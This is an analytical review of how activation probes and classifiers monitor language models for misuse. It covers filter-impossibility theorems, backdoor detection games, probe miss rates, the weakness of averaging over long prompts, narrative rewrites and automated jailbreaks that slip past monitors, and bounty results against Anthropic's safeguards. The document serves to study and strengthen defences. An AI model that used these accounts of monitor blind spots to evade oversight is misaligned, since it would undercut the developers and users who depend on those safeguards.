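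- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. If users could send only a hundred approved prompts, a simple list would be a perfect filter.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take almost no time to create but a long, predictable time to solve, even for someone with many computers. The standard example requires squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n, a product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes knows a shortcut, and cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

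In the proof, the harmful content of a prompt depends on the solution to such a puzzle, which the model has time to find but the filter does not. The model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal anything odd.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that an outside filter is supposed to work whatever model it guards, so a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee. That argument is sound, but it does not show that every model is impossible to filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result in concluding that there will always be a way through any protection a developer builds. The theorem also describes what happens as t grows, so it does not settle whether a particular filter can protect a particular model.

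In two variants, the filter fails under standard cryptographic assumptions even if it has more computing power than the model. Either the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use. Both variants require a model built to cooperate with attackers, which a user with only prompt access normally cannot arrange.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, which read both the prompt and the model's reply. It too covers filters with more computing power than the model, but it applies only where neither the filter nor the model can directly measure how harmful a reply is, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear years later. Villa and colleagues restate the theorem in their own formalism and show that the construction changes the definition of harm along with the model, so that prompts and replies that used to count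 as benign become harmful. This limits what the theorem implies for misuse monitors, since an expert can often recognise working malware or instructions for making a weapon from the text itself.

### Why access to the internals is not enough

The theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover activation probes, because a probe reads the model's internals while the model runs. A probe does far less computation than most filters, but it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. If the model solves it, the solution has to pass through the model's computations, where a probe might be able to detect it.

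*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the conference version of Ball, Gluch and colleagues' paper, concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses. A filter with both could still fail, because a model could hold the relevant information in a form that no linear probe can read.

Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can fail even with complete access to a program. They study a game about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave on a rare input called the trigger. An attacker chooses a program, and a trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker prepares a second version that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with its trigger,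 sees the program's full description, and has to say which version it is.

If programs can be arbitrary circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two versions with the same behaviour look alike. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. Their game is about altered programs, whereas most misuse involves a malicious user and an unaltered model. For activation monitors, the result rules out any general argument that a defender who can inspect everything can detect everything.

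The same paper shows that defenders can detect triggers in a simpler kind of program, the decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and answers at the end of a branch. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, a defender can do this just by checking how many questions the tree asked. A change that affects only a few inputs has to involve an unusually long branch, and a random input rarely ends up on one. This detector takes no longer than running the tree once, and like an activation probe, it relies on how the program reached its answer. But the tree's structure lets the defender prove that a rare exception must involve a long branch, and the developer of a probe has no such proof for a language model.

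## How well do probes catch harmful prompts that were not adapted to them?

Without a proof, a developer has to measure how often a probe fails. The easiest case to measure is a user who writes a harmful prompt without taking the monitor into account. Kramár and colleagues tested this case at large scale on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. The test is hard because harmful cybersecurity requests look a lot like defensive work and somewhat like ordinary programming.

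### Google's test on cyberattack prompts

The small training set held 1,928 short attack prompts collected by security experts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. The team trained 100 copies of each probe design from different random starting values and used separate validation data to choose the best copy and set its threshold.

The test data differed from both on purpose. The harmless validation prompts had nothing to do with coding, for example, while the harmless test prompts were all about coding. Three kinds of attack appeared only in the test:

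- Long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed among large amounts of public code.
- Known jailbreaks, which the team applied to the short attack prompts.
- Narratives, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten a short attack as part of a story. A second model checked that the reply was still harmful, so a rewrite that had lost its harmful meaning did not count.

The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The table gives the test results for three probe designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

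| | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
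| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security questions | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on long prompts and known jailbreaks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and narratives as Flash did. The 41 training conversations may have been too few for the probe to learn to recognize multi-turn attacks.

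A single summary figure would hide most of these differences. The selected probe had a weighted test error of only 2.64%, yet it missed more than 40% of the narratives. Another design, from an automated search, had almost the same weighted error, 2.87%, but missed 42% of the known jailbreaks and only 28% of the narratives.

The miss rates also depend on how the developer weighs missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár's team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. At the higher weight, the selected design missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, and 42% of narratives, down from 70%, but it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.2%.

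Some of these rates are probably based on a few hundred attacks each. For example, 7 misses in 231 long attacks would give the 3.03% miss rate. If those were the counts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The jailbreak set has about 17,000 prompts, but it reuses the same short attacks many times, so it contains far fewer independent examples than prompts.

The team calls the narratives "adaptive red teaming", which is only partly accurate. An automated search had improved the rewriting instructions beforehand, but each rewrite was a single attempt with no feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

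### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The averaged linear probe scores every token and takes the mean:

score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

Suppose a probe averages its token scores and has a threshold of 0. A harmful request of 50 tokens that each score 10 has a mean of 10, so the probe flags it easily. In a 900,000-token prompt where every other token is code that scores −1, the mean is −0.9994, almost the same as for the code alone. Each token of the request would have to score about 18,000 to bring the mean up to 0.

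An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps with prompts of moderate length. If each token of the request gets 150 times the weight of a token of code, the request accounts for 94% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt, because the longer prompt contains so much more code. When the team trained the attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much.

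The selected probe avoids the problem by never averaging over the whole prompt. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which produces a value v and a weight α for each token. It then computes a weighted mean over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = the largest value, over all positions t, of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

(The real probe does this with ten sets of values and weights.) Some of these windows lie entirely inside the harmful request, and their scores do not depend on how much code surrounds it. The team could therefore train this probe on short prompts alone.

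Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely, because every extra window is another chance for one. A linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. A design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so Kramár and colleagues also combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts that score between the two go to the language model. In the simplest cascade, by contrast, the second classifier checks everything the probe flags.

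The language model can therefore correct both the probe's false alarms and its misses, but only when the probe's score is inconclusive. As in the simpler cascade, an attack that the probe scores low enough to let through never reaches the language model.

In the team's results, a cascade with Flash as the second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The best setting sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The lower weighted error may not mean fewer missed narratives, because false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses.

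The evidence for the size of the gain is weak. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most settings, and the team advises caution about the ranking. The intervals also measure different things. A probe's interval estimates how much its error would change if the team trained another 100 copies and kept the best, while Flash's interval estimates how much its error would change with another test sample. The probe's interval therefore doesn't account for the chance that the few hundred attacks were unrepresentative. The team also chose the best setting using the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

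### Prompts from a source the probe has never seen

A probe can do well on one kind of input and fail almost completely on another, as Google's long prompts show. The same can happen with short prompts from a new source. Researchers usually train a probe on one part of each dataset and test it on the rest, so the test prompts are new but were written by the same people, in the same format, as the training prompts.

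*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on whole datasets excluded from their training. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under the usual split and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

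The gap may arise partly because most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify a prompt correctly just by detecting which dataset it came from. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. But information about the dataset is hard to separate from information about harm. When Fomin removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on held-out data fell by 1.75 points. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap. He does not claim to have proved that these shortcuts cause the gap, because disabling the ones he had identified made almost no difference.

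*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what probes learn, using a language model to replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its grammar. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. Probes that had scored at least 98% on the original data flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the phrasing was changed as well, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned the typical form of a harmful request along with, or instead of, its meaning.

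Each of those probes was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, which partly explains the result. Adding many harmless questions with the same phrasing would make that shortcut less useful, but more data does not fully solve the problem. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained probes on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, and AUROC still fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on held-out datasets, depending on the probe design.

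Recall fell much more than those figures suggest. At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe's recall was 97.4% under the usual split. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, its recall averaged 38.9%, and the best of the five designs reached only 46.3%. The linear probe's recall on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%.

Even these results overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because David and colleagues reset the threshold for each held-out dataset to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, which a provider cannot do for traffic it has not seen. With a fixed threshold, the linear probe flagged 93% of 5,000 harmless prompts that asked a model to use software tools, while the attention probe flagged 0.5%. On another harmless set, made up of longer conversations involving tools, all five probe designs flagged at least 97%.

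One partial remedy is to add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. The server then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the reply. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that this raised AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points, and that some benefit carried over to probes that read many tokens. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, ranked them about as well as asking whether they were malicious. The improvement is useful but much smaller than the gaps that Fomin found on some models.

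A monitor also has to catch harmful prompts that the model would not refuse on its own. Mishra and colleagues compared probes with the models' own refusals on reworded prompts, at the same false-alarm rate. Probes that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Part of that 12-point gain came from unusually worded refusals that the researchers' automatic check had miscounted as answers.

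### Typing errors and rounding errors

Real traffic also differs from test data because people make typing mistakes. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. To measure the effect, they added a few common mistakes to each message, mostly near the end, changing 3.3 characters on average. A person could still read the messages easily.

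When messages contained typos, the recall of a linear probe that read only the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, though its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The three probe designs that drew on the whole message lost at most 0.5 points of recall. The activation at a mistyped word changed direction by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of the change remained ten tokens later. A typo near the end of a message can therefore disturb a last-token probe, while a probe that draws on the whole message still has many unaffected tokens to use.

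The designs differed more clearly when typing mistakes affected about half the words. The attention and maximum-based probes lost about 4 points, while one that averaged over all tokens lost 17. The team describes this as a stress test, and few people make that many mistakes.

Training a last-token probe on messages with typing errors recovered about 70% of the loss. Adding a fixed piece of text after the message and reading the probe there worked better, raising recall on the mistyped messages to 98.7%. This text only moved the reading point away from the errors and, unlike the instruction in the later study, did not ask the model to classify anything. It also helped with new datasets, but average recall there was still only 47.2%.

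The same prompt may also produce slightly different activations from one run to the next when the provider runs it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether a probe's verdicts change between runs, using three models, three batch sizes and three levels of numerical precision. Probes that read the prompt changed 0.076% of their verdicts, while probes that read the twentieth token of the reply changed 2.8%.

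Most of that increase came from changes in the text. Rounding sometimes changed which word the model chose next, so the two runs produced different replies. Where the replies differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched at every point checked. In the highest-precision format, changing the number of requests processed together changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

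The changes went in both directions about equally, so they barely affected overall accuracy. They matter more to someone auditing a particular decision, who may not be able to reproduce it. The probes in this experiment detected spam and positive film reviews. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because they work at low false-positive rates on harder data. Even so, rounding seems a minor problem compared with a change of dataset.

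### Which claims hold for users who do not adapt?

Claims about a monitor's false positive rate on a provider's current traffic are the best supported, because the provider can measure the rate on a random sample. But the result covers only the kinds of traffic in the sample. If the provider of a chat service starts letting its model use software tools, it has to measure the rate again, because the monitor may flag almost everything.

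A claim about recall is much harder to extend beyond the test data. David and colleagues measured a recall of 97.4% on about 54,600 harmful prompts, which gives a margin of error of less than 0.15 percentage points. That margin applies only to more prompts from the same datasets. On another dataset, recall could be 93.5% or 0.5%.

To support a claim about new sources, the developer should count sources instead of prompts. If a probe worked well on all 29 independent held-out sources, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most about 10% of similar sources. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 sources without a failure. Existing probes fall far short of this standard. The linear probe's recall exceeded 80% on only two of the seven mixed datasets.

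Overall recall also depends on the mix of attacks that people send. Suppose 80% of attacks are short and 20% take several turns. At the rates that Kramár and colleagues measured, the selected probe would miss about 12% of all attacks. If the proportions were reversed, the same probe would miss about 23%. Test sets do not show the real proportions, and a provider cannot learn them just by counting its own flags, because that count leaves out the attacks the monitor misses.

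The Google results support narrower claims. At a threshold that flags about 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, the selected probe misses roughly 9% of short attacks like those the experts collected and 2% of the same attacks combined with known jailbreaks. Those figures apply to someone who types a request once or copies a jailbreak from the internet without checking whether it still works, but not to someone who rewords a refused request to avoid another refusal.

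## What holds when a prompt-only user adapts to the monitor?

A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again as often as the provider allows. The most detailed public test of an activation monitor against such users is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026). The system it describes guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 to break it.

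### How the system reaches a verdict

The system is a two-stage cascade. When the smoothed score of its all-layer probe crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a small Claude model that Anthropic fine-tuned to judge prompts and replies together. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above 0. If the probe gives −1 and the classifier gives 3, the final score is 0.8 and the system refuses. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35 and the reply continues. Either score can outweigh the other, so the probe affects the final decision as well as which exchanges go to the classifier.

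Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. To avoid the classifier, an attacker has to keep the probe's score below a threshold low enough that about one ordinary exchange in 18 exceeds it.

In the probe's weighted training loss, if z is the average score of the 16 tokens ending at a given token, that token's weight is

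weight = e^z / (the sum of e^z over all tokens in the exchange)

If a harmful exchange opens with 90 harmless tokens where z is −4 and ends with ten tokens where z is 2, the last ten receive 98% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for rating the opening harmless. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the most confident false alarm. This suits a live monitor because a single false alarm is enough to cut off the reply to a user.

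### Why a second opinion helps

Averaging two classifiers' scores reduces error only to the extent that the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each classifier scores harmful exchanges 4 units higher than benign ones on average, and its scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, either classifier alone would miss about 18% of harmful exchanges. Averaging the two would lower the miss rate only to about 16% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, but to about 3% if the correlation were 0.3.

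The real correlations are unlikely to match these figures, but the direction agrees with the finding that the probe's scores differed more from a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores differed from each other. All of them were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The text classifiers are separate models that process the same text, while the probe uses the activations of the much larger model that is writing the answer.

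The benefit is limited to exchanges that the probe escalates. The measured correlation also comes from stored attacks, whose writers were not trying to fool this pair. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both will miss, so the pair's errors may coincide far more often.

### Seven thousand stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues first compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which earlier red-teamers had tried to extract dangerous information. They included only red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

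Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than against the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as low as against the larger. Smoothing and weighting the loss each helped, and the probe did best with both. The probe and the larger classifier together did better than either alone, and better than the two text classifiers together. When the larger classifier checked only the exchanges that the probe escalated, the pair still outperformed the larger classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute.

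Some details make these results look better than they are. The team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after part of a harmful answer had appeared, and acknowledges that this may understate the attackers' success rate. It also tuned the weights for combining each pair's scores on the same exchanges it used to report the results, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests, but these false alarms barely show up in an average over ordinary chats.

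More importantly, the attacks were written before the probe existed. Testing on them shows how the probe handles a large, varied set of jailbreaks by skilled people, but none of those people had seen its refusals.

### What the bounty hunters found

For the adaptive test, Anthropic gave red-teamers access to the guarded model and eight questions about weapons, and asked them to find one prompting strategy that worked on all eight. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that passed on more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

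The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no strategy that passed on all eight questions. Anthropic had run similar tests on three earlier systems, none of which used a probe.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Passed on all eight | Real traffic refused |
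|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% |

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. In the bounty, a universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight questions, and nobody found one. Elsewhere, the same paper defines it as a strategy that works on a majority of questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability seems to meet that definition, since it passed on at least six of the eight questions.

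An attacker who gets past the classifiers also needs a useful answer. Two strategies that had worked against the oldest system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham's team expects attackers to find strategies that reduce accuracy less.

### Could the improvement be luck?

The newest system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and the oldest had 13 in 695,000, so the newest system's rate was less than a third of the oldest's. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts for the newest system and about 1.0 to 3.2 for the oldest. These intervals overlap for most of their length.

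A direct comparison gives a similar answer. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break. The newer one received 22% of the combined attempts, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22% chance of turning up there. The chance that one or none would do so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A difference this large in the newer system's favour would therefore arise by luck about 15% of the time, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. With twice as many attempts and the same rate of vulnerabilities (two in 396,000), that probability would have been about 5%.

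Even 15% is probably too favourable, because the attempts were not independent. The testers made about one attempt every 32 seconds, so many were presumably small variations on the one before. A skilled person may also find several related vulnerabilities. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of people and distinct ideas than to the number of prompts. The count also depends partly on the classifier under test, because it includes only attempts from accounts that the classifier refused more than 5% of the time.

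The tests differed in other ways. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the grading criteria and raised the top reward from about $25,000 to $35,000. These changes should have helped or motivated testers, which would make the newest result more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for strategies that worked on fewer questions, so testers had less reason to pursue or submit partial successes. The guarded models also changed, and a newer model may refuse more by itself. Cunningham's team thinks this matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is.

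The paper also notes that the newest system had the longest minimum time to a first discovery, 30 hours. This comparison is biased because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

The best reason for caution is that a bounty can fail to find an attack that exists, as happened with the cascade of two text classifiers. Participants made 569,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as the newest system received, and nobody succeeded on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade had no probe, so this doesn't show that the newest system is equally weak.

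### How much is due to the probe?

The fairest comparison for the newest system, which adds a probe, is with that same cascade, because it is the most similar earlier system. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the newest system and five in 569,000 on the cascade. If the two were equally hard to break, a difference at least this favourable to the newest system would arise by chance about half the time (one-sided p-value of about 0.51). The human tests therefore provide no real evidence that adding a probe made the system harder to break.

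They do provide some evidence that the probe reduced the computing power needed without an obvious loss of security. The newest system needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing power, but its refusal rate is slightly higher, at 0.050% against 0.036%. Anthropic's often-quoted drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is relative to the original 2025 version. Anthropic's later rebuild of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

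The evidence that the probe improves detection comes from the 7,000 stored exchanges, where adding it to a text classifier reduced successful attacks. Nobody has published a human red-teaming result for the probe alone. A clean test would randomly assign testers to two versions of the same guarded model, one with the probe and one without.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representation of a request. The bounty did not test this claim separately. If it is true for Claude, part of the reason may be that outsiders cannot read Claude's activations.

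### Tests of the Fable models

Anthropic used a similar design for the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a probe again screens all traffic and a language-model classifier checks what the probe escalates. Anthropic expected the safeguards, though imperfect, to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much more specific claim than a low miss rate.

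The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the hardest published test. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete long ones. Testing was still under way when the model came out. UK AISI warned that its methods were new to such long tasks and the testing window was short, so these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

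A public bounty gave a result much more favourable to the defences. In about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks. The target was Claude Opus 4.8, protected by the same text classifier and a probe trained for that model, so the result applies only indirectly to Fable 5. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks heavily, because they had no programmatic access to the model, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real customer may be able to do both.

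Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could retry from earlier points. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is better evidence of improvement than the change in bounty results, because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. But it measures the combined effect of all the changes, including a much broader definition of what to block.

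Outside firms, which mostly tested the guarded version of Opus 4.8, had mixed results. One spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Another, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting earlier work to the final safeguards and found a strategy for exploiting a flaw in Firefox. The difference between these results reflects the attackers as much as the monitor.

The Fable 5 results also come at a different operating point. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This figure covers several safeguards, and a session can contain many exchanges, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 0.05% of exchanges. Still, Fable 5's red-team results and the earlier system's refusal rate can't be treated as the performance of one system.

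That operating point can change after the tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company initially blocked almost all biology questions, then retrained its biology classifier in August and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Any claim about adaptive attackers would need new adversarial testing, because the earlier, broader blocking may also have stopped some attacks.

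For the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than that nobody found a universal one, because a broad jailbreak that is hard to find and use could rank below "critical". That is the highest of five levels on the draft scale Anthropic published in July, which scores a jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

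Comparisons between companies are weak evidence about probes, but they show how much results depend on the attacker's effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, used a fixed collection of common attacks in July and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. Each jailbreak cost about $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. Specialists get further than this, and UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

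The institute had already found in 2025 that every system it tested was vulnerable, though UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes a roughly 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, attributes such gains to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models. Protection can therefore vary widely across types of harm within one model. Red-teamers took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and a claim based on that result would not cover harms that the company had worked on less.

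### Refusals, bans and patches

Some prompt-only attackers can get past a defence by learning only whether each attempt was blocked. In February 2026, UK AISI reported a fully automated method that used only this information to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on that defence with one complete success. The human result is for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which had no probe, but for any monitor, hours of human red-teaming are weak evidence of what an automated attack can find.

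Trajectory Labs later spent about five days applying the same method to Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The newer safeguards may be harder to break, or five days may not have been enough.

An attacker who needs many attempts triggers many flags, which a provider can count by account. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user would average 0.5 refusals in 1,000 exchanges. An account refused 5% of the time, the cutoff Cunningham's team used to identify active red-teamers, would average 50. If false alarms were independent, the chance of an ordinary user getting ten or more in 1,000 exchanges would be less than one in a billion. A provider could then investigate accounts that reach ten flags with almost no risk to innocent users.

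In practice, false alarms cluster on certain users. A virologist or security engineer may get dozens in a week for honest work, so a simple limit on flags would fall mainly on legitimate experts. Providers can reduce this problem by checking who those people are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use the same model under looser safeguards. Once these organisations have moved to such programmes, repeated flags on an ordinary account become more suspicious.

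Bans make repeated attempts harder but don't strictly limit them. If an attack needs 5,000 blocked attempts and the provider closes each account after ten, the attacker needs 500 accounts. How hard those are to get depends on payment and identity checks, not on the probe. Bans also don't stop an attacker who practises elsewhere and arrives with a prompt that works the first time. A bounty that lets people continue after hundreds of refusals may understate the protection that a service with bans gives.

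After an attack succeeds, the provider can still find it and retrain the monitor. Anthropic prepared for this by requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses the data to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, and that it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

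The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next variation.

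Some attacks exploit design weaknesses that retraining cannot easily fix. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak by government red-teamers that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the exploit. Cunningham's team also found during testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, even if the classifiers worked perfectly. A detection claim therefore has to cover the whole service, and it stops being valid when the provider changes any important part of that service.

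### A secret in the activations

The work discussed so far keeps the monitor fixed until the provider updates it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) instead treats monitoring as a game in which the provider holds a secret key. The attacker knows the original model and how the monitor works, but not the key. The attacker sends prompts until the model gives a harmful reply, and wins if the monitor fails to flag that first harmful reply. Otherwise, the provider wins.

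A retrained linear probe finds nearly the same direction again, so Aremu's team chooses the direction at random and trains the model further to fit it. The key determines this direction, a random list of numbers w, for each monitored layer. The training pushes the model's activations towards w when it writes something harmful and away from w when it writes something harmless. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the model's predicted words, so that it keeps behaving as before.

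To check a reply, the monitor measures how closely each activation h points in the secret direction:

similarity = (h·w) / (‖h‖ × ‖w‖)

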